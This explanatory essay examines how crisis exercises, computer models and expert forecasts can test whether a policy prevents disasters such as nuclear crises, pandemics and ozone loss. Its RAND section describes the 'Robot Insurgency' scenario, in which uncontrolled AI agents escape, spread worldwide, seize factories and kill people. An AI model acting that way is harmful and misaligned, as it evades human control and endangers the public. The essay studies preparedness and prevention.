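Prevention was part of the method from the start. In the last step, Millot and his co-authors wanted the nuclear players to discuss both policies that would make such crises less likely and policies that would limit the damage if one happened anyway. When RAND used the method again in 1995 to study cyberattacks, in *Strategic Information Warfare*, the last step was about measures that could avert the crisis.

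Many participants in the crisis exercises concluded that American policy should concentrate on stopping such crises from becoming possible. Most wanted more effort put into measures such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but doubted that these would succeed, because the few countries causing trouble were also the ones most likely to threaten American interests.

Some therefore favoured a more radical idea, "virtual abolition", in which the existing nuclear powers would give up all but a handful of their weapons. They assumed that fewer other countries would then want any, and that the great powers could isolate the remaining few or disarm them by force. Most players found these assumptions hard to accept without more analysis. Millot and colleagues also mention that the plan could backfire, since an ambitious country might secretly build weapons because the great powers' small arsenals looked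 less daunting.

The exercise could not settle whether virtual abolition would work, because nobody played the ambitious country, and players could propose a treaty without facing someone who wanted to break it. RAND had considered a two-sided game, with one team as the United States and another as a new nuclear power. It rejected this because the games might develop too differently to compare, and because running them would leave researchers less time to observe the players. That choice was sensible for RAND's purpose of finding out what the people who shape policy in Washington were thinking. Millot and colleagues claim to have found the main schools of thought, but expressly do not claim statistical relevance.

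One of the four feared futures did not come about. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had handed the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia. The players had discussed this outcome, and Millot and colleagues foresaw that Ukraine might ask for American security guarantees in return. Ukraine did receive written assurances in 1994. The players, who were Americans advising an American president, were poorly placed to judge whether Ukraine would have kept the weapons without those assurances, because that depended on what Ukraine's leaders wanted and could afford.

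More than 170 people took part in the 1995 cyber exercises or the tests that preceded them, and in the great majority of groups the players considered the threat more serious at the end than at the beginning. The designers at RAND admit they deliberately packed the worst threats they came across into one short crisis. The players may have learned something true about cyberattacks, but part of the change may come from having spent hours imagining a bad one.

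### The "Day After AGI" exercises

In 2025 RAND began using the method for crises caused by advanced AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a shorter version that takes two hours and requires no preparation. Usually, 10 to 16 players take the roles of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future and unfolds over two turns, the second usually worse than the first.

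RAND ran one of these scenarios, Robot Insurgency, four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has taken over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. There are reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that no one controls. The agents, whose motives are unknown, have spread through computer systems worldwide and are seizing factories.

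What the players wanted to do in the first turn depended mostly on whom they suspected.

- If it was China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China.
- If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks.

A government can hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time. The players therefore wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly, and some "no-regret" measures that would help regardless of who the attacker was, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

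RAND's note-takers looked for the issues that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the plans, or "playbooks", they wished somebody had written. Smith and colleagues list seven main capabilities and five playbooks. The capabilities include a way to shut down selected machines, secure communications, a private channel to Beijing, and backups for finance, food and health care. Players disagreed about one of the playbooks, which is for telling the public what to do. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would destroy equipment needed to end the crisis.

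None of the twelve would stop a developer from losing control of its AI. On a bow-tie diagram with the loss of control in the middle, nearly everything on the list belongs on the right, among the measures that limit the damage. RAND asked players to go back and discuss how to prevent or soften the crisis in only some of the runs, so the focus on limiting damage is not the result of players considering prevention and rejecting it. Even the backcasting that Smith and colleagues report was partly about how to install shutdown switches, which are useful once a machine is already dangerous.

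Smith and colleagues at RAND argue that the US government is unlikely to deal with the effects of artificial general intelligence mainly by making policy in advance, because those effects could be very large and are hard to foresee in detail. They think policy is more likely to evolve through crises and incidents that demand a response, so the government should at least have its responses ready.

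This is a plausible prediction about American politics and a good reason to write contingency plans, but it is no reason to think that prevention would fail if somebody tried it. Many of the players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once a rogue AI had spread as widely as it does in the second turn. If they were right, waiting for the crisis would be a poor way to make policy for this danger, and a measure that made the loss of control less likely could be worth more than all twelve items on the list.

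### Why these results cannot show prevention

In every run of Robot Insurgency, the AI agents escape because the designers wrote the escape into the scenario. It would have happened whatever law the players wished Congress had passed, so the runs cannot show how any policy affects the chance of an escape. The players are probably well placed to suggest policies worth testing, but their belief that a policy would have helped is an opinion about a counterfactual, even when twelve experienced people share it.

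The agreement between runs is good evidence that the US government would struggle in this crisis, but weaker evidence about which capabilities it needs most overall. All four groups wanted better ways to identify an attacker. However, RAND had given them all the same crisis, in which the main unknown was the attacker's identity. A group that knew from the start who was responsible would probably have asked for something else. Similarly, the players wanted to understand a rogue AI's psychology after the designers had given them an AI that did not communicate.

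RAND has since used the format on a much larger scale, though with the same limits. According to *"Day After" AGI Games*, RAND has run hundreds of these simulations. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants about an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. Another *Infinite Potential* volume, on economic disruption, draws on 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026. A further RAND report draws on 26 games in five scenarios. One of those scenarios is also in the economic volume, so the two totals may overlap.

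Some of the later recommendations are more preventive. The economic volume calls for trials of shorter working weeks and a universal basic income before a crisis makes calm discussion impossible. Both are reasonable to try, and trials would provide evidence about them that a game cannot.

The seven Societal Warfare games show how easily players' beliefs can be reported as findings. In the scenario, China uses propaganda to exploit American anger about AI and then attacks AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that the players found that hostile messages succeed because their audiences already distrust the government and AI companies, not because the messages are convincing. The players, who were former officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers playing cabinet members, may be right, but nobody tested the messages on an audience. If they are wrong, the recommended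 remedy of building public trust might do little to stop such a campaign.

### How the UK planned for a pandemic

In planning for pandemics, the British government prepared thoroughly to endure a feared scenario but gave little thought to stopping it. The Department of Health's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy*, from November 2011, was still the government's only pandemic strategy when Covid-19 arrived. It was based on a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but believable version of a risk that planners use to decide how much capacity they need. For flu, up to half the population would fall ill and up to 2.5 per cent of those people would die if no treatment worked, or about 790,000 deaths in a country of 63 million.

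A scenario of this kind describes a single point in time. It is useful for working out how many hospital beds and mortuary spaces a country would need, but it includes no earlier stages at which a policy could keep the number of deaths down.

Hallett (2024), who chairs the official UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concludes in *Module 1 report* that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic" and that its strategy "failed adequately to consider prevention". NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service trusts in England, lists five flaws that the Inquiry found in how the UK assessed risk. Two of these are that planners concentrated on the impact of a disease at the expense of preventing its spread, and that they relied too much on a single scenario, pandemic flu.

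The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths* makes a stronger charge, that planners assumed a certain level of illness and death was inevitable and gave no consideration to mitigating or suppressing the disease. Hallett's "adequately" seems more accurate, since the government had stockpiled antiviral drugs and planned to buy vaccines, both of which would reduce illness. But it had no plan to stop people from infecting each other on a national scale. In its strategy, the government expected that a new flu virus would inevitably spread, whatever local measures anyone took.

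That expectation was defensible for flu. People usually fall ill about two days after catching it, which leaves very little time to find the people they have met. The early strains of Covid-19 typically took about five days to cause symptoms, so contact tracers had a better chance. The planners mistakenly applied an assumption about flu to pandemics in general. Hallett found that they never considered a new disease that reached pandemic scale and required contact tracing as the first step in controlling it.

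The exercises had the same gap. The best known is Exercise Cygnus, held over three days in October 2016 by Public Health England, then the national public health agency. More than 950 participants faced a flu pandemic close to the reasonable worst case, which could kill between 200,000 and 400,000 people. According to The Independent, the exercise led to the conclusion that the country's capacity was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

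This finding was important and correct, but the organisers had set the exercise in the seventh week of the pandemic, when the virus was already everywhere. Players could not close a border or trace the first hundred cases, so nobody could discover that the UK had no system for large-scale contact tracing. Hallett found that no exercise before Covid-19 had covered mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or lockdowns. In her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report*, she adds that nobody had ever properly tested the 2011 strategy, and that the government neither applied nor adapted it in 2020.

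A smaller exercise came closer to addressing prevention. Exercise Alice, held in February 2016, dealt with an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus, and one of the resulting actions was to compare the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. So an exercise could prompt officials to consider how to stop a disease from spreading, but they still had to follow it up. Hallett lists the failure to learn enough from past exercises among the system's main flaws.

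Hallett says that better preparation and greater resilience might have avoided some of the human and financial cost of the British epidemic, but she doesn't claim that a ready-made system for testing, tracing and isolating people would have prevented it. England built a tracing service in 2020, with a budget of £37 billion over two years, but by March 2021 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee could find no clear evidence of how effective it had been overall. However, that service started in the middle of an epidemic, and the argument for preparing one in advance is that tracing works best while few people are infected.

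The UK Covid-19 Inquiry wants future planners to use a wider range of scenarios in place of a single worst case, and to consider preventing and mitigating an emergency as well as dealing with its consequences, according to its *About this module*. It also wants the government to test its pandemic strategy at least every three years. How much those tests reveal about prevention will depend on how early in the outbreak they begin. A test that opens with a cluster of unexplained pneumonia abroad lets ministers try to act early and can show whether they are able to.

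### Turning an exercise into an experiment

An exercise can do more than collect suggestions if the organisers run it many times, with the policy in half the games and without it in the other half. Suppose someone claims that a hotline between Washington and Beijing would prevent an AI crisis from ending in war. The organisers could proceed as follows:

1. Start the game before the decision that the hotline is supposed to change.
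2. Write two versions that are identical except that one has the hotline.
3. Have different people play the governments and companies involved, as the AI Futures Project does in its tabletop exercise, so that somebody can refuse to answer the telephone.
4. Assign players to the two versions at random.
5. Decide beforehand what counts as war, and let a judge who doesn't know which version was played apply the definition.

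The estimated effect is then the share of games with the hotline that end in war, minus the share without it that do.

Random assignment matters because groups of players differ so much. These were the players in the four runs of Robot Insurgency:

| Run | Senior government figures, current or former | Government staff, current or former | Senior analysts | Junior analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
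| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

If RAND had introduced a new capability in the fourth run and the players had handled the crisis better than those in the third, the improvement might have come from either the capability or the players' experience. Everyone in the fourth group had worked in government, while most of the third were junior analysts. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion. This is good practice for a discussion, but in an experiment it would make it hard to tell what caused any difference in results.

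Smith and colleagues say that players in future runs may be able to identify the attacker quickly, or may face a version of the scenario in which infrastructure is better protected. If RAND let a randomly chosen half of the groups identify the attacker quickly, it could compare how often each half wrongly blamed China and moved towards war. This would test whether the capability helps prevent a war started by mistake, but not whether it prevents the AI's escape, which would happen in both versions.

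Such a test would need many games. Players in one room influence each other, so a game with twelve players provides one result, not twelve. With a war rate of p₁ in one version and p₂ in the other, the number of games needed in each version is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If a hotline reduced the share of crisis games ending in war from 50 to 30 per cent, the organisers would need about 90 games with it and 90 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With ten to 16 players a game, that means roughly 1,800 to 2,900 people. To detect a fall from 50 to 40 per cent, they would need more than four times as many games. If they ran only two games of each version and the hotline had no effect, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that both games with it ended peacefully and both without it ended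 in war.

An experiment on this scale would be expensive but plausible, since RAND has already run hundreds of games. RAND would have to devote most of its games to one scenario and stop improving that scenario between games.

### A wargame with 580 players

Researchers have run wargames as experiments. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer describe one with 580 players, in which teams acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed state in a crisis with another. The researchers varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that could disable the rival's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable to such an attack, so some teams had both and some had neither.

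In the games, the teams that had the cyber weapon posed a greater danger than the vulnerable teams, because confidence in the weapon encouraged them to attack the other side's nuclear forces more aggressively. Vulnerability created no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first, although many strategists have worried that a government that fears losing control of its missiles might fire them first. Vulnerability did have a less direct effect. It encouraged players to automate the decision to launch or delegate it to commanders, which could make an accidental launch more likely.

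The game did not test a policy, but its results suggest that an agreement not to develop cyber weapons against nuclear command systems could reduce the danger by removing a temptation. They also suggest that reassuring governments about their own systems might achieve less than one would think. A convincing scenario about a frightened government could easily have led to the opposite conclusion.

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer call their design "quasi-experimental", meaning it lacks some of the controls of a full experiment. The players also worked in teams, so there were far fewer than 580 independent results.

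### Are the players like the real decision-makers?

The usual objection to such games is that none of the players was running a nuclear-armed state in a crisis. A lecturer or retired colonel who orders an attack in a game faces no serious consequences, while real leaders have to worry about voters, rivals and generals, and know that people will die.

An experiment deals with part of this objection. If players are too ready to fight, say by 10 percentage points in both versions of a game, the error disappears when the organisers subtract one result from the other. But subtraction does not remove errors that arise because players and leaders respond differently to the policy itself. A player might trust a hotline because the instructions say it works, while a president might suspect that the person at the other end is lying.

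Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) combines 162 comparisons of how political elites and ordinary citizens responded to the same experimental treatment. Kertzer concluded that political scientists overstate the gap between the two groups' decisions. This suggests that students and analysts can be useful stand-ins for leaders, but answering an experimental question is very different from governing during a nuclear crisis, when leaders may be exhausted and frightened.

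A game that starts in a crisis also cannot show whether the policy changes how often crises happen. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a crisis in a given decade, and half of all crises end in war, so the chance of war is 5 per cent. A hotline reduces the share of crises that end in war to 30 per cent, and the experiment detects this correctly. But if leaders who trust the hotline take more risks, and the chance of a crisis doubles to 20 per cent, the chance of war rises to 6 per cent despite the hotline's success in the experiment.

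Crisis exercises are best suited to the steps in a scenario that depend on people's choices, such as whether a government would keep a treaty or whom it would blame for an attack. For everything else, the players have to rely on what the organisers tell them. An exercise can show whether ministers would order contact tracing in the first week of an outbreak, but whether the tracing would then stop the virus depends on how fast it spreads, which researchers would need an epidemic model to estimate.

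## How do computer models compare futures with and without a policy?

With an epidemic model, researchers can run the same outbreak twice, once with contact tracing and once without. Nobody can do that with a real outbreak. People who model economies, the climate or the atmosphere follow much the same procedure:

1. Write equations for how the thing they care about changes from one day or year to the next, and estimate the numbers in them from data.
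2. Check that the model reproduces the past.
3. Run it without the policy.
4. Change only what the policy would change, and run it again.
5. Repeat both runs with other values for the uncertain inputs.

The policy's estimated effect is

M(policy, θ) − M(no policy, θ)

where M is the outcome, such as the number of deaths, and θ (theta) stands for everything else the modeller has assumed. Because θ is the same in both runs, only the policy differs between them, as Pearl's "do" requires. That is true inside the model, at least.

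The simplest epidemic model assumes that everybody mixes evenly and that recovery brings immunity. If each infected person would infect R others in a population with no immunity, the share z that eventually catches the disease satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

With R at 2.4, about 88 per cent of people catch the virus. A policy that cuts everyone's contacts by a third for the whole epidemic lowers R to 1.6 and the share infected to 64 per cent, so it spares 24 per cent of the population. But R is uncertain early in an epidemic. If R without the policy is 2.0, the same policy spares 34 per cent, and if it is 2.6, only 20 per cent. The runs with and without the policy therefore have to start from the same R. Comparing a run without the policy at 2.6 to a run with it at 2.0 would suggest that the policy spares 45 per cent, but part of that difference comes from assuming a less contagious virus.

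### "The Limits to Growth"

The best-known attempt to compare such futures for the whole world is *The Limits to Growth* (1972). A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote it for the Club of Rome, an international group worried about humanity's long-term problems. The book has sold 10 million copies, according to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament*. The team's model, World3, linked population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources, and simulated the years 1900 to 2100.

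In the "standard run", people go on behaving as they had for the previous century. Industry grows until it has used up much of the world's resources. Mining what is left takes more and more capital, which leaves less to replace worn-out factories, so industry eventually shrinks. Farms and hospitals depend on industry, so food production and medical care fail, and the death rate rises.

The team then added one technological remedy after another, most of them starting in 1975.

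| Run | What the team assumed | What ended growth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No great change | Resource depletion |
| Double resources | Twice the available resources | Pollution |
| "Unlimited" resources | Double resources, plus recycling that cuts new material per unit of output to a quarter | Pollution |
| Pollution control | "Unlimited" resources, plus a quarter of the pollution per unit of output | Food shortage |
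| Higher farm yields | Pollution control, plus twice the yield from all land | Pollution |
| Birth control | Pollution control, plus no unwanted births | Food shortage, about 20 years later than with pollution control alone |
| All of these | Pollution control, higher yields and birth control | Food, resource and pollution crises together |

In fault-tree terms, each remedy blocks one route to collapse but leaves another open. In the run with higher farm yields, for example, each unit of industrial output causes only a quarter of the pollution, but industry soon grows to produce four times as much, which cancels the improvement.

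To avoid collapse, the team had to limit growth itself. Stabilising the population was not enough, because industry kept growing until resources ran short. In one stable run, births equal deaths from 1975 and investment only replaces worn-out capital from 1990. People also recycle, pollute less, buy more services and fewer goods, make things that last longer, look after the soil and prioritise feeding everyone. Average income settles at about half the American level of the time, or three times the world average. The team also tested a version with looser limits on population and industry, starting the policies in either 1975 or 2000. With the later start, the world used about as many resources during the 25-year delay as it used in the 125 years to 2100 with the earlier start.

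This is a weaker test of policy than it may appear, because the model does not simulate people deciding to have fewer children. The team added an equation that made births equal deaths, which it called "as mathematically simple as it is socially complicated". The run therefore shows that collapse would not happen without certain conditions, but it does not test whether any government could adopt such a policy or get people to comply. The Club of Rome report acknowledges that the model cannot show how to reach the stable state.

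### Were the conclusions built in?

Critics objected that the collapse followed from the model's assumptions. *Models of Doom* (1973), by Cole and colleagues at the University of Sussex, made this case and was described in American Scientist as the most carefully argued rebuttal. In the same year, the economist William Nordhaus similarly criticised Jay Forrester, who had founded the modelling method the team used. He compared Forrester's approach to putting a theory of disease into a computer and announcing, based on the output, that cancer will be gone in fifty years.

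The results depend heavily on how much material industry is assumed to need per unit of output. In the book, the world in 1970 has enough resources for 250 years at that year's rate of use. If use grows by 4 per cent a year, they last about 61 years. Doubling the stock extends this only to about 78 years, so the second run in the table was unlikely to end very differently from the first. But if industry also uses 4 per cent less material per unit of output each year, total use stays roughly level and the original stock lasts at least 250 years.

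In the technological runs, industry and population can keep growing exponentially, but most of the improvements the team added happen only once, so growth eventually outpaces them. The team made this choice because it thought that cutting pollution to less than a quarter was probably unrealistic, given how steeply the cost rises as the last pollutants are removed. That is a claim about future technology, which running the model does not test.

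Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) replied to Nordhaus in *The debate on World dynamics*, and *The Limits to Growth* itself addresses the general charge. In the book, the MIT team says that the pattern of growth and collapse depends much more on how the parts of the model affect one another than on the exact numbers. The team also says that politicians already rely on mental models, and that writing assumptions down lets other people criticise them. Nordhaus partly agreed. In an interview in *Debate sobre el crecimiento*, he credited the team with trying to make explicit and quantitative what people had grasped only as an impression.

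The point about written assumptions seems right, since writing them down let the critics find the weak one. The point about structure is less reassuring. The result survives changes to the numbers, but that doesn't answer the critics, who objected to the structure, in which technology improves in single steps. In *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, Allen (1975) examined two modified versions of the world model for RAND and concluded that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated its suitability for policy. The method still has defenders, including a writer for Resilience who argues that economists are trained to expect smooth, gradual change, while real systems sometimes crash.

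Herrington (2022), in *The Limits to Growth model*, compared real-world figures on population, industrial output, food, pollution and other variables with four scenarios from a later version of World3. The closest matches were one with doubled resources, which ends in collapse from pollution, and one with exceptionally rapid technological progress, which ends in some decline but no collapse. Both scenarios show growth until about now, so we cannot tell from fifty years of data which outcome will follow. Rapid technological progress avoids collapse in this later version, whereas every technological run in the 1972 book ended in collapse.

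### Imperial College's Report 9

Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) published projections for Great Britain and the United States on 16 March 2020 in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, usually known as Report 9. The team, at Imperial College London, adapted a model built for pandemic flu, which simulates individual people who meet at home, at school, at work and elsewhere. In the main runs, each infected person at first infects 2.4 others, and 0.9 per cent of infected people die.

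If there were no control measures and nobody changed their behaviour, 81 per cent of people would catch the virus, and about 510,000 would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. A rough calculation for Great Britain gives a similar figure. If 81 per cent of about 65 million people caught the virus and 0.9 per cent of those infected died, there would be about 470,000 deaths.

Ferguson and colleagues then compared two strategies. Mitigation slows the epidemic without stopping its growth, while suppression pushes the number of people each case infects below one. These are the results for Great Britain:

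| Strategy | Deaths | Peak demand for critical care |
|---|---|---|
| No measures, no change in behaviour | 510,000 | More than 30 times capacity |
| Mitigation: isolating cases, quarantining their households and distancing the over-70s | About 250,000 | At least 8 times capacity |
| Suppression: isolation, household quarantine and distancing for everyone | 85,000 to 98,000 | About twice capacity |
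| Suppression: the same, plus closing schools and universities | 8,700 to 39,000 | Within capacity |

The suppression figures cover two years, and their ranges depend on when the count stops and how many critical-care cases trigger the distancing and closures. Ferguson and colleagues expected the virus to rebound whenever the measures ended, so suppression would have to continue, at least on and off, until a vaccine arrived.

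A fixed end date can make a comparison of policies misleading. In one result, isolating cases and quarantining households for only three months reduces deaths by 31 per cent. When distancing for the whole population is added for the same period, the total reduction is only 13 to 19 per cent. The stricter policy prevents so many early infections that few people are immune when it ends, and a large second wave follows.

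Britain went into lockdown a week after the report, and the 510,000 deaths did not happen. The estimate depended on a condition that Ferguson and colleagues described as unlikely at the time and that was never met, so the lower death toll doesn't make it a failed forecast.

The actual death toll cannot prove the number right either, so researchers have to check its inputs, for example by using antibody tests to estimate how many people had caught the virus and what share of them died. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, supplies code files that reproduce the report's tables, and these files received an independent certificate. This is good evidence that the model produces the published figures, but not that its assumptions were correct.

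### What people would have done anyway

A better objection is that the baseline may leave out the many people who stay at home without an order when they hear that a deadly virus is spreading. The comparison would then attribute the effects of their caution to the policy.

In the simple model from earlier, a law that cuts contacts by a third reduces the share of people infected from 88 to 64 per cent. If people would have cut their contacts by a quarter on their own, 73 per cent would have been infected without the law. The law then prevents infection in 9 per cent of the population, rather than the 24 per cent implied by assuming that people would not have changed their behaviour.

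Ferguson and colleagues considered it "highly likely" that behaviour would change significantly without government orders, and listed the extent of this change among the report's very large uncertainties. But the 510,000 figure excludes such changes, so subtracting the deaths under a policy from it measures the combined effect of the policy and people's own caution.

The runs with and without the policy both have to include voluntary changes in behaviour. If voluntary caution had kept deaths without a policy to 300,000 rather than 510,000, it would be wrong to conclude that mitigation saved only 50,000 lives, because some of the same caution would have reduced deaths under mitigation too. Behaviour may also differ between the runs. A lockdown might frighten people into being more careful than the law requires, or it might reassure them and make them less careful.

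The objection also applies to estimates of cost. If customers would have avoided restaurants anyway, a law that closes them causes less economic damage than a comparison with normal trade suggests.

Leaving out voluntary caution does less harm to the report's main conclusion, that hospitals would be overwhelmed even with the best mitigation and that suppression was therefore the only viable strategy. For critical care to cope under mitigation, voluntary caution would have had to reduce peak demand by at least another seven-eighths. People might have reacted that strongly to news of full hospitals. But the report puts the delay between a change in behaviour and its effect on hospital cases at two to three weeks, so people who waited for that news would have reacted late.

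### The Lucas critique

Lucas described a general version of this problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). He argued that the relationships in an economic model come from people's decisions, which change when policy changes. A relationship estimated under one policy may therefore not hold under another.

His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Many economists read it as a menu from which a government could choose lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas described a world in which that reading fails. A baker who sees the price of bread rise cannot tell at first whether people want more bread or all prices are rising. The baker guesses that it is partly the former and bakes more. Across the economy, output is then

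output = normal output + θβ × (actual prices − expected prices)

where β is how strongly producers respond to a better price for their own goods, and θ is the share of a surprise price rise that they attribute to their own market.

As an invented example, let θβ be 0.5 and average inflation be 2 per cent. In a year when inflation is 4 per cent, prices are 2 per cent higher than people expected, and output is 1 per cent above normal. An economist with data from such years would find that each extra point of inflation raises output by half a per cent, and would predict that 6 per cent inflation raises it by 2 per cent. But if the government keeps inflation at 6 per cent, bakers come to expect that rate, output returns to normal, and the relationship that held in the earlier data no longer holds.

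More erratic inflation would change θ too. Producers would learn that most price rises are general and would respond less to each one. In the notation used for the two runs, the effect of a policy is really

M(policy, θ under the policy) − M(no policy, θ without it)

Lucas accepted that the models of his day forecast well over short periods. But he argued that this accuracy does not show that a model can compare policies, because the forecasts mostly cover periods when policy has not changed much. Likewise, World3's match with fifty years of data does not show that it can compare policies.

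Models that compare futures with and without a policy depend on assumptions about how people will behave. The MIT team assumed that family size and people's choices of goods and food would follow past patterns, but admitted that these "would certainly be greatly revised" once incomes began to fall. Report 9 assumed that half of households would comply with quarantine. Nobody had ever tried such disruptive measures for so long, so there was no record of compliance after five months.

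Economists have tried to build people's reactions to a policy into their models. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes a way to let expectations change along with the policy in an existing model. This replaces the assumption that expectations stay the same with the assumption that people form them rationally. Lucas thought that reactions are predictable only if the policy is a clear rule that people understand. If so, a new policy adopted in an emergency is among the hardest to model.

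### The ozone layer

The ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, is easier to model because chlorine reacts with ozone in the same way whether or not governments sign a treaty. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later tightened the limits until most production stopped.

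In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated the "world avoided", in which production of ozone-depleting chemicals grows by 3 per cent a year from 1974. They compared it with simulations of the observed past, the expected future under the Montreal Protocol, and a world with chlorine held at its 1960 level.

In the world avoided, 17 per cent of the world's ozone is gone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065, compared with 1980. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn has more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics holds steady until about 2053, then falls almost to zero within five years. Garcia, in a later study with a different model, attributes this collapse to a feedback in which cold air favours the reactions that destroy ozone, and the air then gets colder because there is less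 ozone to absorb sunlight.

Newman and colleagues had good reasons to trust the chemistry. Laboratory measurements had established how chlorine destroys ozone, and their model reproduced past observations well, though with slightly too much ozone overall and an Antarctic vortex that was too cold. A second, simpler model gave similar results. But co-author Richard Stolarski said in Universe Today's *Ozone Success Story* that the quantities "may not be absolutely correct".

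The 3 per cent growth rate is much less certain. It seems cautious compared with the 12 to 17 per cent growth in CFC production before 1974, but over 91 years it multiplies production almost fifteenfold. A United Nations assessment quoted by Common Dreams calls growth of 3 to 3.5 per cent an "extreme scenario". Newman and colleagues say nobody can predict how much CFC an unregulated world would have produced.

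This baseline also leaves out spontaneous behaviour. It assumes that nobody received the 1974 warning, so the comparison measures the effect of the discovery and everything people did about it, including the Protocol. It also assumes that industry makes more CFCs every year until 2065, even as people sunburn faster and faster. Governments would almost certainly have acted before then, and without the 1987 Protocol they might well have agreed on a treaty in 2010.

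### What observations can confirm

Scientists can now detect the policy's effect in the atmosphere. In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (2025), Peidong Wang, Susan Solomon and colleagues looked for and found the pattern of change, by month and altitude, that a decline in ozone-depleting chemicals should produce. Wang explains in *Detection and attribution in stratospheric ozone recovery* that the result's 95 per cent confidence means natural variability alone is unlikely to have caused the pattern. MIT News reports that the study attributes the recovery mainly to the reduction in those chemicals, not to weather or greenhouse gases.

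Observations support the link the policy depends on, that less chlorine leads to more ozone. They can't confirm that two-thirds of the ozone would have been gone by 2065 without the treaty, because nobody will ever observe that much chlorine in the stratosphere. They also can't show how much CFC the world would have produced without it.

The recovery also depends on continued compliance. According to IIR's *Quantifying ozone recovery*, ozone could return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current rules stay in place. Chemistry World's *New production breaking the Montreal Protocol demands a concerted response* reports that someone has broken those rules by making new CFC-11.

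### Why the ozone case is firmer

The ozone study shares a weakness with the other two: it relies on a guess about what people would have done without the policy. In the ozone study, though, the guess affects only one part of the calculation, the amount of CFCs people would have made. The effect of a given amount of chlorine on ozone is a matter of chemistry, which scientists have tested in the laboratory and in the atmosphere, as chlorine levels both rose and fell.

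Readers can also use the simulation by Newman and colleagues with a different guess about how fast production would have grown. Chlorine rises steadily through the simulation, so a reader who expects slower growth can look up the ozone loss at a lower level of chlorine. The same loss would then come at a later date, and some details that depend on the climate at the time would change, but most of the result would stay the same.

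Report 9 combines a biological question, how often infected people die, with a behavioral one, how much people reduce their contacts. Only the first has a measurable answer, although treatment changes it. A team could separate the two by first reporting deaths for each level of contact, whatever the reason for it, and then estimating how much of the reduction in contact a law would cause. People who disagreed about how cautious others would be without a law could still use the death estimates.

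This is harder to do for *The Limits to Growth*, because technology, prices and family size appear in almost every equation. There is also only one world economy, and it has not yet been through the collapse that the model describes. The MIT team claimed validity for each run only up to the point where growth ends, but a prevention test depends most on accuracy after that point.

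## Can forecasters estimate how much a policy would reduce a risk?

Nobody has reliable equations for whether someone will release a dangerous virus, or whether a border clash will become a nuclear war. Researchers can still ask a panel of well-informed people to estimate the risk. To test a policy, they ask each person for three probabilities:

1. the chance of the harm as things stand, P(H)
2. the chance of the harm if some feared development happens, P(H | A)
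3. the chance of the harm if that development happens and the policy is in place, P(H | A, policy)

The drop from the second answer to the third appears to be the policy's effect in that scenario. A survey costs far less than hundreds of crisis games, and it gives a number for the whole chain of events, including the steps nobody can model. The number's usefulness depends on how the panel understood the third question and whether anyone can check the answer.

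### Biological risk and safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) deals with the fear that AI will help people make biological weapons. The Institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, 27 of whom knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. It also questioned 22 "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments.

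Everyone estimated the risk that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again for 13 hypothetical achievements by large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, assuming the models reached them in early 2026. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers working out why an experiment went wrong. For the questions about safeguards, the experts assumed that AI had enabled 10 or 50 per cent of non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus.

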